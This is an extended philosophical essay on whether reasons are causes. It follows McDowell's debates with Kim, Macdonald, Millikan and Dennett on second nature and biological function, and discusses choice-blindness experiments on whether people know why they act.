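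Kim would object more fundamentally that a real cause must produce its effect, as a hammer drives in a nail, and not just make a difference to it. McKay also thinks of ordinary physical causation in this way. If all causes are of this kind, then the nerves and muscles seem to produce the braking by themselves, and Woodward's account is about something other than causation. But the passenger claimed only that the driver braked because of her concern for the man, not that the concern pushed anything. His claim is true if she would have driven on without that concern and nothing else would have made her brake. The exclusion argument gives us no reason to doubt this.

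Woodward's account does not, however, explain what it is to act for a reason. The thought about the weight on the rope counts as a cause on this account, because the climber's grip would have held if we had removed the thought. A person's thoughts of Paris would also count as a cause if they made her brake. Interventionism explains how reasons can be causes, but we still need the connection McDowell emphasises between what the driver did and what her reasons supported.

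### Explaining by reasons without causes

Some philosophers think Davidson was wrong to treat reasons as causes. Julia Tanney holds that we explain an action by reasons when we place it in a wider context that shows what kind of action it is. Someone who sees a woman tipping good milk down the sink may be puzzled until he learns that she is about to go away for a month. He then understands that she is clearing out the fridge. According to Tanney, he has not had to guess at a hidden event that set her arm in motion.

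Many everyday explanations work like this, and Tanney is right that we seldom think about inner events when we give them. Her view is less convincing when two contexts fit the same action. She can say that the driver's wider life shows which reason she acted on, since Driver A also slows down for people when there are no police about. But a driver who nearly always brakes for people might be so angry one evening that she brakes only because of the police car. The driver's usual habits would then suggest the wrong reason. Tanney could answer that we should look more closely at what this driver was ready to do that evening in her anger. If so, she is relying on facts like those in the table, and it hardly matters whether she calls them causal.

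Giuseppina D'Oro, who draws on the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood, argues that explanations by reasons and by causes answer different questions. The historian wants to know what Louis was thinking when he turned away from Holland, while the physiologist wants to know why a limb moved. D'Oro thinks the exclusion problem arises only if we treat the two explanations as rival answers to one question. Her view is close to McDowell's distinction between two kinds of understanding. McDowell could have stopped at that distinction, because his argument that an explanation by law cannot show what anyone ought to do does not depend on whether reasons are causes.

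He has good reason not to stop there. The man on the crossing would like to know whether the driver's concern for him had anything to do with where the car stopped, and he would be disappointed to hear that her concern belongs to one inquiry and the car's position to another. D'Oro is right that the two explanations do not compete, but that could be true even if both are causal.

Pamela Hieronymi raises a different complaint in *Reasons for Action* (2011), that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation. On Davidson's account the causes are a belief and a desire, but if we ask the driver for her reason for braking, she will probably say "There was a man on the crossing" and not mention her state of mind. This should not trouble McDowell much. He thinks that people can take in facts directly, so he can say that the man's being there was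 her reason, and that it led her to brake by way of her seeing him.

### What McDowell leaves unexplained

McDowell says little about how reasons cause things. In a passage that Cheng quotes in *Self-Determining Subjectivity*, he protests against a "scientific hijacking of the concept of causality", the assumption that all causal thinking must rest on causal relations that we can describe in physical terms. Richard Gaskin complains that this is "merely negative", since it tells us that causation by reasons is not a special case of physical causation but not what it is. Cheng sympathises with McDowell's aim of removing the assumptions that make the mind seem puzzling, but he still wants a positive account, and he doubts that this is a disguised wish to reduce reasons to something else. Niemi (2008), in *Mieli, maailma ja referenssi*, a Finnish study of McDowell, finds that McDowell's ideas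 often remain metaphorical, and tries to supply an account of "rational causation" using a theory of levels of organisation in nature.

McDowell could answer Gaskin that we can say a ball broke a window without first defining causation. McKay's objection, that McDowell's remarks about causes are inconsistent, is harder to answer. McDowell told McKay in January 2012 that there is a single causal nexus, one network of causes to which both reasons and physical events belong. McKay argues that there must then be facts about what causes what, whatever explanations people accept. He borrows Ogden Nash's joke that the wind blows because the trees wave their branches. McDowell agrees that this remains false even if everybody believes it. So when a man raises a glass, it should be equally a fact that physical forces moved it and that his intention did. McDowell accepts both but doesn't say how they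 are related.

McKay has found a real gap, but it is an inconsistency only if the two causes must compete. McDowell could close much of the gap by borrowing from Woodward. He already traces the idea of a cause to what children learn, and a child who drops a cup to see what happens is intervening in Woodward's sense. The same notion applies to the glass, which would have stayed on the table if either the man had not wanted a drink or the nerves in his arm had not fired. It would also answer Bilgrami's complaint that McDowell drops strict laws only for actions, because it does not require them anywhere. It does not exclude them either, so McDowell could say that the driver's concern for the man caused her braking without placing the braking outside natural law.

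## Are reasons part of nature, and where do biology and animals fall?

Someone could accept that the driver's concern for the man made her brake and still find it strange that any animal responds to reasons, since stones and stars do not. McDowell answers that responding to reasons is *second nature* to human beings. We acquire the capacity through upbringing, and it then belongs to our nature as much as digestion does.

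He models this on Aristotle's account of ethical character. A girl learns to be generous when her parents tell her to share her sweets, praise her when she does, and talk to her about how her brother feels. If all goes well, she comes to see her brother's disappointment as a reason to share. McDowell thinks people learn to recognise reasons of every kind this way, and he calls the process *Bildung*, a German word for education that forms a person. It consists mainly of learning a language. Dimitrakos (2020), in *Integrating first and second nature*, quotes McDowell's description of a language as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". A child who learns the word "promise", for example, also learns that having promised to come is a reason for coming.

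In his replies in Willaschek's volume, McDowell compares this process with puberty. A newborn boy has no beard and cannot respond to reasons, but he has the potential for both, and each develops as part of "the normal maturation of human beings". The comparison is imperfect, because a boy will grow a beard even if nobody ever speaks to him. But McDowell uses it only to show that a creature can naturally acquire a power it lacked at birth, and that there is "nothing spooky" about this.

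Second nature does not guarantee that people get reasons right. Christoph Jedan pointed this out in Münster, and McDowell agreed that a vice is as much second nature to the person who has it as a virtue. A father can bring up his son to cheat at cards, for example. McDowell says we can find out who is right only by thinking about the reasons themselves, starting from whatever outlook our own upbringing gave us. He compares this to Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to repair his ship while at sea.

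### Bald naturalism and rampant platonism

McDowell wants to avoid two views of how reasons are related to nature. *Bald naturalism* holds that whatever is natural can be fully understood in terms of natural science. *Rampant platonism* holds that science leaves reasons out and that they therefore lie outside nature, "constituted independently of anything specifically human". On this second view, it is sheer luck that our species can detect them.

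In *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, McDowell contrasts his own *liberal naturalism* with *restrictive naturalism*, which tries to fit thinking and knowing into the realm of law. He argues for the liberal view that what happens in a life is part of nature, because a life is something that a living thing leads. We can describe some of what happens in human lives, such as drawing a conclusion, only by mentioning reasons, so on his view these things are part of nature too.

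A bald naturalist, or a "hairy" one, as Fodor calls himself in the London Review of Books, will deny that describing these things requires mentioning reasons. The argument does not refute him, but it helps people who already agree with McDowell that explanations by law cannot replace explanations by reasons, and who fear that this commits them to something supernatural.

### The correction of 2000

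*Mind and World* contrasts reasons only with laws, which leaves it unclear where animals belong. A dog chasing a squirrel is not weighing reasons, but nobody understands the chase by citing a law of nature either. Four contributors to the Münster colloquium complained that McDowell had not said what he meant by a law. He replied, in Willaschek's volume, that the problem was worse than they thought, because natural law fits much animal behaviour badly however one defines it. He admitted that he had worked with an "unsatisfactorily monolithic" idea of what to contrast with reasons.

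He also admitted that human beings are not the only creatures with a second nature. A dog can learn to roll over when its owner says "Roll over". The dog acquired this habit by training, but we understand it in much the same way as we understand its pricking up its ears at a noise. So the line between first and second nature is not the line between what we understand without reasons and what we understand by them:

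| What happens | First or second nature? | How do we understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stone falls | First | By a law |
| A dog chases a squirrel | First | As the behaviour of an animal of that kind |
| A dog rolls over on command | Second | By its training |
| A driver brakes for a man on a crossing | Second | By her reasons |

McDowell now contrasts the last row with all the others, and he no longer claims that the others have much in common. He says the natural needs no unity beyond what it gets from its contrast with the supernatural.

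A dog that stops rolling over once it sees that the biscuit tin is empty seems to be responding to a reason, so it may seem unfair to group it with stones. McDowell can accept much of this. Macdonald reports that he allows that animals know things, so a cat stalking a mouse really is aware of the mouse. But he thinks that only a creature with a language can step back and ask whether something is a *good* reason. A cat that stalks a dead leaf may discover its mistake and walk off, but it does not wonder whether it was too hasty. McDowell therefore speaks of responsiveness to reasons "as such". The empty tin changes what the dog does, but the dog does not assess it as a reason. This difference is real but narrower than the phrase "space of reasons" suggests, and it puts a one-year-old child in the same category as the dog for now.

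McDowell's view of experience separates people from animals more sharply. A dog has no concepts in McDowell's sense, so it cannot have experiences that draw on concepts, as an adult's do. McDowell also denies that a dog has experiences just like ours but without the concepts, because he thinks that idea would revive the Myth of the Given. Wright objects that this conflicts sharply with what we ordinarily think about pain. A baby with earache seems to feel what we feel, although she lacks the concept of pain. Wright suggests that a thinker might be able to bring an experience under concepts even if the experience does not depend on concepts to exist. McDowell already says something similar about facts, which he thinks anyone could in principle think but which do not depend on anyone thinking them.

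Haddock notes in *McDowell, Transcendental Philosophy, and Naturalism* that McDowell later said explicitly that creatures without reason can be in states that are *about* things. This makes it easier to say that a dog sees a squirrel. It helps less with pain, where what matters is how the dog feels.

### Macdonald's appeal to biological function

McDowell's correction gives the naturalist a new option. If science has ways of understanding things other than bringing them under laws, one of them may accommodate reasons. Macdonald thinks explanation by function can do so.

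Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping helped our ancestors survive and have children, which is part of why there are hearts today. On the historical account that Macdonald accepts, pumping is therefore the heart's function, and thumping is not. A heart that cannot pump is defective even though it obeys every law of physics, and it would still be defective if an epidemic damaged most of the world's hearts. So biologists seem to have the kind of standard that McDowell found missing from explanations by law, one that does not merely describe what generally happens.

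Functions also do not reduce to physics or chemistry. Two physically identical organs could have different functions because natural selection had favoured them for different effects, and two physically different organs could have the same function. This dependence on history is a problem for *teleosemantics*, the theory that the functions of mental states determine what they are about. Critics imagine a "swampman", a creature with no history that is physically identical to a living person. On this theory he has no functions and so no thoughts, which many people find absurd. Macdonald answers that a whole system of thoughts springing up in an instant would be magic. McDowell cannot consistently object, since he doubts that a creature could be *born* at home in the space of reasons.

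An easier objection is that acting rationally involves more than spreading one's genes. But natural selection is not the only process that selects. In an example Macdonald takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, taste once guided people fairly well towards nourishing food, and we still choose food by taste even though it now often misleads us. Pain discourages some kinds of behaviour, and rewards encourage others. Each of these processes sets its own standard, and the standards can conflict. Someone who avoids the dentist meets the standard set by pain but not the standard of health.

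Functions can also be new. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan, a leading teleosemanticist, compares people with copying machines. A copier's function is to reproduce whatever someone puts on the glass. If someone copies a new drawing, the copier has the function of producing a pattern that no copier has had to produce before. Similarly, people are born with a capacity to form concepts out of whatever they experience, so a woman's concept of a bicycle can have a biological function although her distant ancestors never saw one.

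This brings Macdonald close to McDowell's account of upbringing. Parents and teachers encourage some of a child's responses and discourage others, so *Bildung* looks like another process of selection. Macdonald cites Wittgenstein's remark that a signpost guides us because we have been trained to react to it in a certain way. He asks why scientists should be able to explain how a dog came to roll over on command, but not how Ann's brother came to infer that the museum was shut.

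McDowell might answer that Ann's brother can reflect on his inference. But other animals may also be able to monitor their own thinking to some extent, and Macdonald thinks it is up to scientists to find out whether they can explain this ability. He concludes that McDowell must show that the standards of reason differ from *every* standard that a history of selection could produce.

### McDowell on Millikan

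McDowell had already criticised teleosemantics in *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, first published in 1999, where he defended the German logician Gottlob Frege against Millikan. Frege distinguished the thing we think about from its *sense*, the way we think of it. Suppose the driver believes that the man on the crossing is a stranger and that her dentist is not, without realising that the man *is* her dentist. She is not irrational, because she is thinking of him in two ways. For Frege, we must distinguish senses finely enough that we never have to say that a rational person accepts and rejects the same thought at once.

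Millikan replies that Frege assumes, without being entitled to, that a mind in good order, by which she means a head that is working properly, must be rational about what its thoughts refer to. But whether the driver has anyone in particular in mind when she thinks "that man" depends partly on who is in front of her, so a properly working head cannot guarantee that she does.

McDowell agrees with Millikan that a healthy head is not enough for rationality, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that a mind in good order must be more than a healthy head. A healthy kidney also passes from one state to the next as it should, but none of its states justifies another. Since Millikan cannot say that the head does the thinking, she ascribes rationality to a system made up of the head and its surroundings. McDowell finds this grotesque. On his view, the animal that walks and sleeps also does the thinking,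 and the street only gives the driver something to think about.

This is a good reply to Millikan, but it has little force against Macdonald, who does not locate the mind in the head. He quotes McDowell's remark that we can understand intentionality only in the context of an organism's life in the world, and says that teleosemanticists agree.

In a footnote to his essay, McDowell responds to Millikan's claim that biologists study what things are *for*, not what happens in a lawlike way. He answers that biology still belongs to the realm of law, but that its laws rest on functions instead of on what actually happens. This fits badly with his own account, in which explaining an event by law means showing that such things generally happen. A thing's function may be something it rarely does, as with sperm cells, almost none of which fertilise an egg.

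### Who has to prove what?

McDowell had given up that answer by the time he replied to Macdonald. In the reply, he praises Macdonald's account of function and accepts that biologists can understand things scientifically without bringing them under laws. This kind of understanding covers trained dogs. Human reasoning is also biological, because it goes on in the lives of animals, but it is not *merely* biological, because we understand it in terms of reasons.

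McDowell, however, denies that he has to prove that science cannot accommodate reasons. He would have to only if we should assume that it can until somebody shows otherwise, and he sees no ground for assuming this. In his view, the idea of second nature has already removed any worry that reasons would be supernatural, so nothing motivates the project of accommodating reasons within science except "a bare faith in the universal scope of the natural sciences". He prefers to start from the older view that human beings are unique among living things in being free. He does not claim to know that the project will fail.

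"Bare faith" is too harsh, since biologists have explained how eyes came to look designed, and it is reasonable to hope that they can explain more. Someone with no worries about the supernatural may also want to know how children, or our remote ancestors, came to reason. But McDowell is right that even if a research project is promising, nobody has to show that it cannot succeed.

McDowell could have made a stronger reply by asking whether functions supply the right standard. Suppose a girl's family praises her whenever she concludes that a herb cured somebody's cold, because the cold went away after the person took it. The praise selects for her habit of inference, so on Macdonald's account the habit works properly when she draws such a conclusion. Yet she has little reason to believe it, since colds go away anyway. Macdonald can point out that other processes select against the habit, as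 when medical schools train it out of their students. But then the two kinds of training set different standards, and we can't tell from their histories which one she ought to follow. To decide that, we have to think about what counts as evidence of a cure.

As McDowell conceded to Jedan, an upbringing can make bad reasoning second nature as easily as good. This limits what McDowell can use second nature to explain, and it limits Macdonald's use of selection in the same way. A history of selection can explain how people come to have standards of reasoning. For it to explain why some standards are better than others, Macdonald also has to say which process of selection matters, and he has not done so.

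### Does second nature explain anything?

Wright doubts that McDowell has avoided rampant platonism. McDowell and the rampant platonist both say that the demands of reason are there whether or not anyone notices them. To mark the difference, McDowell adds that ethical demands are not alien to the contingencies of human life, that an ordinary upbringing is enough to reveal them, and that they are essentially within our reach. Wright thinks that a rampant platonist could accept all of this. She can agree that what is kind depends on what people happen to need, and she can say that an ordinary upbringing awakens a special, non-natural faculty. She would disagree if McDowell meant that the *principles* of ethics would have been different had human nature been different. But McDowell wants his view to cover logic too, and no such claim is plausible there, since *modus ponens* would still have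 been valid if everybody had reasoned badly.

McDowell draws the distinction more clearly in Willaschek's volume, in reply to Niko Strobach. The rampant platonist thinks that reasons come first and that our ability to recognise them is a fortunate extra. Her usual opponent thinks that human responses come first and that we project reasons onto the world. McDowell holds that we cannot understand either without the other. Humour is a helpful comparison because it is hard to say what makes a joke funny without mentioning people's sense of humour, or what a good sense of humour is without mentioning which jokes are funny.

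This separates McDowell from the rampant platonist, and to that extent it answers Wright. It is less convincing for logic than for jokes. We cannot explain why a conclusion follows without using our own grasp of what follows from what, but every explanation relies on that grasp, and this does not show that whether the conclusion follows depends on us in any way.

Wright also asks why a reminder about education should help anyone who is puzzled that the natural world contains demands of reason at all. He would rather begin with how we use the language of a given subject. In arithmetic, he thinks that if we can explain how statements about numbers get their meaning and by what standards they count as true, no further question remains about where numbers fit into nature. McDowell gives no such account of talk about reasons. The fact that we learn it in childhood is not enough, since some children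 also learn to read horoscopes, and that does not make astrology more credible.

In his reply to Greenberg and Willaschek, McDowell says he never meant to do so much. He describes his approach as therapeutic. He tries to remove one particular worry, and expects that the urge to find something mysterious will soon return in another form and need a different treatment. He also regrets writing that our animal potentialities give reason a "foothold" in the realm of law, because this seemed to commit him to explaining how reason is continuous with the rest of nature.

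This may be enough for someone who feared that reasons must be supernatural. But Wright's puzzled naturalist wants to know what it is for something to *be* a reason, and she learns nothing about that from being told she was brought up to recognise reasons.

### Reason and animal nature in later work

Haddock thinks McDowell's claim that reason is "natural" has content, though it may seem empty, because McDowell says that what human beings are born with limits the kinds of second nature they can acquire. For example, we may be unable to experience objects except in space and time because of the way we are built. Creatures built differently might not have this limit, and for all we know our own limits could change. But Haddock argues that McDowell would do better to drop this idea, which he thinks conflicts with McDowell's later account of knowledge. That account follows Hegel and seems to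 require a thinker who is not limited by such accidents of biology.

Boyle and Mylonaki's *Reason in Nature* (2022) collects eleven critical essays on McDowell's position. The editors, quoted in Longworth's 2023 review, are concerned with how to acknowledge the "transformative significance that reason has for human lives" without forgetting that we are natural beings. One way to understand this is that reason changes the rest of a person's mind, rather than just adding an ability to an animal mind like a dog's. A hungry woman can ask herself whether to eat now or wait for her guests, and her hunger is then one consideration among others. This is plausible for desires like hunger, but it is harder to believe that reason transforms a toothache, so Wright's objection about pain still has some force.

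Dimitrakos thinks that the greater threat to McDowell now comes from the human sciences. McDowell's correction took account of biology, but psychologists and sociologists study human thought itself. A sociologist might explain a man's belief in free trade by the fact that his family exports wool. Dimitrakos doubts that McDowell can deal with such explanations merely by removing worries. He proposes distinguishing between explaining people's beliefs scientifically and doing without normative concepts altogether, which he argues we cannot do. The sociologist can explain the man's belief without asking whether it is justified, but she still has to ask whether her interviews give her good reason to accept her own explanation.

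## When does a causal explanation undercut a person's reasons?

A causal explanation threatens to undercut a person's reasons when it suggests that they are not why he holds his belief. If a sociologist tells a man that he believes in free trade because his family exports wool, the man may worry that his arguments for free trade had little to do with it. A neuroscientist who describes what happened in the man's brain while he weighed those arguments also explains his belief by causes, but gives him no such worry.

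McDowell needs to account for this difference. He holds that reasons are causes, and he finds it plausible that laws govern the machinery in our heads, so he can't say that every causal explanation competes with a person's reasons. He discusses the machinery in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprint in *Vision and Mind*. The essay is a reply to Daniel Dennett, from whom McDowell takes the distinction between what a person does and what goes on in sub-personal parts of her.

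### Dennett's account of seeing

In a 1978 paper, Dennett describes the visual system as a series of devices that use the light reaching the eyes to work out what is in front of a person. Their results go to a short-term memory store, which supplies the system that controls speech. Dennett suggests that a person is conscious of whatever is available to that system, and he offers "the bold hypothesis that you are a realization of this flow chart". This idea is attractive because it gives the whole person something to report without requiring any part of the flow chart to be conscious.

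Dennett compares seeing to having a "presentiment", such as the feeling that someone is looking over your shoulder, because a person has access to the results but not to the steps that led to them. He says it occurs to him that there are pages in front of him, and he infers that his visual system gave him the idea.

McDowell thinks this gets seeing wrong. A woman who sees a sleeping cat can think "That cat is asleep". A presentiment, however detailed, would let her think only that *some* cat of a certain kind was asleep in a certain place. Her thought is about this particular cat because the cat is in view. McDowell adds that if experience gave us only presentiments, we would have to infer from them that there are cats, and he thinks Hume showed that no such inference is any good.

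Dennett might try to repair his account by having the visual system send a second message, that a cat caused the first. McDowell replies that the system cannot detect whether a cat did. It could only routinely add the same words to every message, which would be "an expression of blind faith".

### What the frog's eye tells the frog

Jerome Lettvin and colleagues titled their famous 1959 paper "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". Dennett prefers Michael Arbib's variation, "What the frog's eye tells the frog", but McDowell defends the original. When scientists speak of the eye "telling" something, they mean that one part of the frog passes a signal to another part, such as the part that controls its movements. No part passes anything to the frog itself. Saying that the frog learns about flies by looking in on these signals would credit it with something like introspection, which is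 absurd. The frog looks at the pond, and if anything tells it that a fly is near, McDowell says, it is the frog's surroundings.

Studying the frog's physiology still affects what we should say the frog sees. The frog's eye reacts to any small moving speck, so we should say that the frog sees, at best, something fly-like at a certain place. Someone who watches frogs catch flies will naturally suppose that they see flies. The physiologist corrects this account of what the frog sees but does not replace it with an account of signals.

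McDowell borrows Dennett's phrase "syntactic engine" for the machinery inside an animal. Like the machine that prints symbols according to their shapes, it responds to the structure of its signals and not to what they mean, though scientists describe it *as if* it interpreted them. McDowell has no objection to this, since a frog with no internal structure could not catch anything, and nobody knows how to explain what the machinery contributes without talking in this way. But he thinks such talk answers only the *enabling* question of what makes it possible for the frog to see, not the *constitutive* question of what the frog's seeing consists in.

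The same difference appears when someone makes a promise. A woman needs working vocal cords to promise aloud that she will come to dinner, and a doctor can explain how they enable her to speak. But her promise does not consist in their movement, and someone who wants to know what a promise is should ask what she has committed herself to.

The same distinction helps with a dispute among psychologists. James Gibson said that animals take in information when they perceive, without processing it. David Marr, who studied vision as a kind of computation, thought Gibson had badly underestimated how much computation perception takes, and Dennett joked that Gibson had made the visual system "a hunk of wonder tissue". McDowell thinks Gibson was describing what the animal does and Marr was describing what its parts do, so they could both be right. He admits that Gibson sometimes seems to deny that the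 parts process information at all, which partly excuses Marr's criticism.

### Is the difference as sharp as McDowell thinks?

Dennett wrote that the brain's skill with syntax "permits us to be interpreted at another level as semantic engines", or beings that respond to meaning. McDowell would say that this skill enables us to *be* semantic engines. For Dennett, having beliefs is just behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by treating one as rational. He can therefore ask why McDowell takes talk about what the frog sees literally but treats talk about what its eye detects as a metaphor, when both help explain what happens.

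McDowell answers that the frog has a life to lead. It needs food, it can do well or badly at finding food, and what it sees affects how well it does. An optic nerve has no needs. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it does not show that having beliefs involves more than Dennett allows.

McDowell also argues that real seeing cannot consist in the workings of parts that only seem to understand anything, because this would make it mysterious how anyone sees at all. This argument needs more support, because a whole may have a property that its parts lack. The wetness of water, for example, may consist in how its molecules behave together, even though no single molecule is wet.

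McDowell has a stronger argument when he points out that seeing involves the thing seen. A brain that had never been in a body, kept alive in a vat, could have the same activity as the brain of a woman looking at her cat, but there would be no cat for it to see. So her seeing the cat cannot consist only in what happens in her brain. It might still consist in what happens in her brain together with its history and its links to cats, which is roughly what Macdonald and others who appeal to biological function believe. McDowell's essay counts against Dennett's flow chart but not against their view.

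McDowell even allows that the flow chart may correctly describe what makes people conscious, if "makes" is meant causally. This concession matters more to the question of undercutting than the dispute over what seeing consists in. If the machinery enables a person to see and think, a description of it gives her no reason to doubt that she did so.

### When the machinery works and when it fails

However much the driver learned about the signals from her eyes to her calf, she would have no reason to take back her claim that she braked because of the man on the crossing. A physiologist could still show that she was mistaken, as the study of the frog's eye showed that the observer at the pond was mistaken. If no human eye could tell a man from a post in such poor light, we would say that she braked because she *took* the shape for a man.

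By contrast, if an epileptic seizure or a leg spasm had jerked her foot onto the pedal, we would have only a physiological explanation.

Intoxication falls somewhere in between. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, gives the example of Bob, who has just been injected with a hallucinogenic drug and, as a result, believes that someone is chasing him. The drug explains his belief but is not *his reason* for it. But if Bob then climbs over a fence, he does so because he thinks someone is chasing him, and that is an ordinary explanation by reasons. The drug undercuts any reasons he might offer for his belief but not his reason for climbing the fence.

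A drunk driver may likewise brake for the man, but a second too late. She braked because of the man, even though the alcohol explains the delay. In such cases we have to ask which step went wrong.

We cannot learn this from the laws of physiology, just as we could not learn from the law about sleep what went wrong in Ann's thinking about the museum. We need to understand the driver as the passenger does to decide which physiological facts count as a breakdown.

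### The stockings and the photographs

In a third kind of case, a person's brain produces her act, but the reason she cites for it plays no part. This kind of case is harder to recognise because she is sober, healthy and ready to explain herself.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, report an experiment run in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they doubted the interviewer's sanity.

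The psychologists discovered this effect by accident when they tried and failed to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled. They found it again with 378 people and four different nightgowns. They suggest that people may have carried over a habit of shopping around, which leads them to put off choosing whatever they see first.

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not measure how often people are wrong in everyday life. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the people's reports.

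The stocking experiment is also limited because it compares only numbers of choices. Some people would presumably have picked the pair on the right wherever it lay, and we can't tell who they were. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to examine individual choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

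Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. They noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including switches that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People shown pairs of very different faces did no better than people shown similar ones.

When people missed the switch, they tended to explain the choice they had not made as readily as their real choices. Raters who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in how detailed, emotional or confident they were. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when one person praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn-looking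 woman.

The same group later repeated the trick in a shop. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) asked customers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before the customers tasted or smelled again. Customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod, they noticed no more than half.

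### Did people really fail to notice?

Perhaps some of them noticed and were too polite to say so. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people reported the switch more often when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened in switched trials even when they reported nothing. They conclude that people detect the switch but hesitate to mention it. Johansson had already rejected this explanation of his own results. He told the British Psychological Society's BPS Digest that interviews after the experiment showed that people had not simply been afraid to speak up.

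None of this evidence settles the matter. A participant who was too polite to speak during the experiment might have been too polite in the interview as well. People who think an experimenter is careless may become more willing to point out a mistake, but they may also look harder for one. The pupil evidence is the most interesting because McDowell's distinction applies to it directly. A widening pupil shows that something in the person's visual system reacted to the wrong face, but not that she noticed it, just as a signal in the frog's optic nerve is not something the frog knows about. To find out whether she noticed, we would need to know whether the switch affected what she thought or was ready to do.

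The question matters because someone who noticed and kept quiet was making up an explanation on purpose, so she misled the experimenter without being mistaken about her own reasons. The 2025 studies therefore suggest that people are mistaken about their reasons less often than the 2005 figures indicate, but they do not show that nobody makes this mistake.

### What do the experiments show about reasons?

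An earlier experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss helps separate two things a person may fail to know. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one of the cords swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum so that they could catch it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help them, and all of them credited the twirling for their solution.

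These people did not know what had made them think of a pendulum, but they knew that they tied a weight to the cord to make it swing within reach. Maier's hint caused the idea to occur to them, but it did not undercut their reason for acting on it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar point about the stockings, arguing that sceptics about self-knowledge confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and then blame people for failing to observe those causes in themselves. A shopper may have chosen the pair on the right because it seemed finer to her, and it may have seemed finer because she looked at it last. She would then have been right about her reason and ignorant only of why she had it, like Bob on the fence. Or she may have settled on the last pair out of habit and thought about its quality only when the interviewer asked, in which case the reason she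 gave played no part in her choice. We cannot tell from the experiment which happened.

It also leaves out an easy test, since nobody put a torn pair on the right. If most shoppers would have passed over a torn pair, they were paying attention to quality, and position only broke the tie between equally good pairs. Their concern for quality would explain why they did not choose bad stockings, and position would explain which of the good pairs they chose.

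In a more troubling experiment described in the same paper, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who overhear what sounds like a stranger having a seizure are less likely to help when more people can hear it. People denied that the others had influenced them, however the psychologists put the question. Yet they could easily have seen the presence of others as a reason not to go, since somebody else might. If they did, we can correct their explanation without leaving the space of reasons, because another *reason* undercuts whatever reason they gave, as in Davidson's case of the person who wants to spare Charlie pain and also wants him out of the way.

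The person who praised dark hair after choosing a blonde gave a reason that cannot have been hers. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical conclusion one might draw, that people normally make up their reasons and that we need special evidence before believing any of them. The main support for this is that the explanations of real and switched choices sounded so alike, which shows only that we can't tell true explanations from false ones by how they sound. Someone who looks at the face she really chose and asks what she likes about it will often find the feature that attracted her, because she is using the same taste, but the same method misleads her when she looks at a face that was switched in.

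The experiments can show that people are often wrong about *which* reasons moved them, but they can't show that reasons never move anyone, because the experiments themselves depend on people acting for reasons. The participants pointed at a photograph because the experimenter had asked them to point at the face they preferred. If their pointing had been a twitch, there would have been no choice for the experimenter to reverse. The psychologists, too, drew their conclusions because they thought the data supported them. This argument is better than saying that a mistake about which reason moved someone presupposes that some reason did. People used to make mistakes about which of their neighbours were witches, even though none of them were.

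### People whose capacity for reasons is impaired

The people in the examples so far could respond to reasons, even if something interfered on a particular occasion. Tumulty asks what McDowell should say about people who grow up without ever fully acquiring this ability. McDowell ties the ability to several other abilities. A person must be able to offer what she sees as a reason, if only by saying "Because it looks that way". She must also understand that hers is one view of the world among many. If she is the only one placed to see that a barn is on fire, for example, she must realise that other people need to be told.

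Tumulty imagines a girl who does not reach this level but who drags her mother into the next room, where her brother is misbehaving. Her family enjoy her delight at getting him into trouble and feel that they see the situation as she does. According to Tumulty, McDowell cannot agree with them. He can say that the girl is really aware of her brother, not merely *as if* aware, like a thermometer that "knows" the temperature. But he has to understand her awareness as he does an animal's, so he cannot say that she, like her mother, acts for reasons of her own.

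Tumulty tries to make this easier to accept. The girl lives in a family, has human relationships, and, like all small children, responds to much in human life that she could not explain or keep going by herself. Tumulty concludes that the girl is *in* the space of reasons without being at home there, and calls such people "permanent resident aliens". Tumulty accepts that a member of another species who shared a human life in the same way would have the same standing. She also stresses that her conclusions concern the philosophy of mind and do not limit what we morally owe to anyone.

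This compromise recognises the girl's place in the family, but it does not allow her family to say that she fetched her mother *because* she wanted her brother to get caught, which is what they most want to say. It is hard to see why they should not say it. She would presumably have stayed where she was if he had been reading quietly, or if their mother had already been watching him. She may be unable to ask whether getting him into trouble is a *good* reason to fetch someone, which is the limit McDowell marks with the phrase "reasons as such". But people can have this ability to different degrees and about different things. A woman who could not follow an argument about free trade may still refuse her soup and, when asked why, say that it is too hot. Tumulty herself says that the abilities on McDowell's list come together only "more or less".

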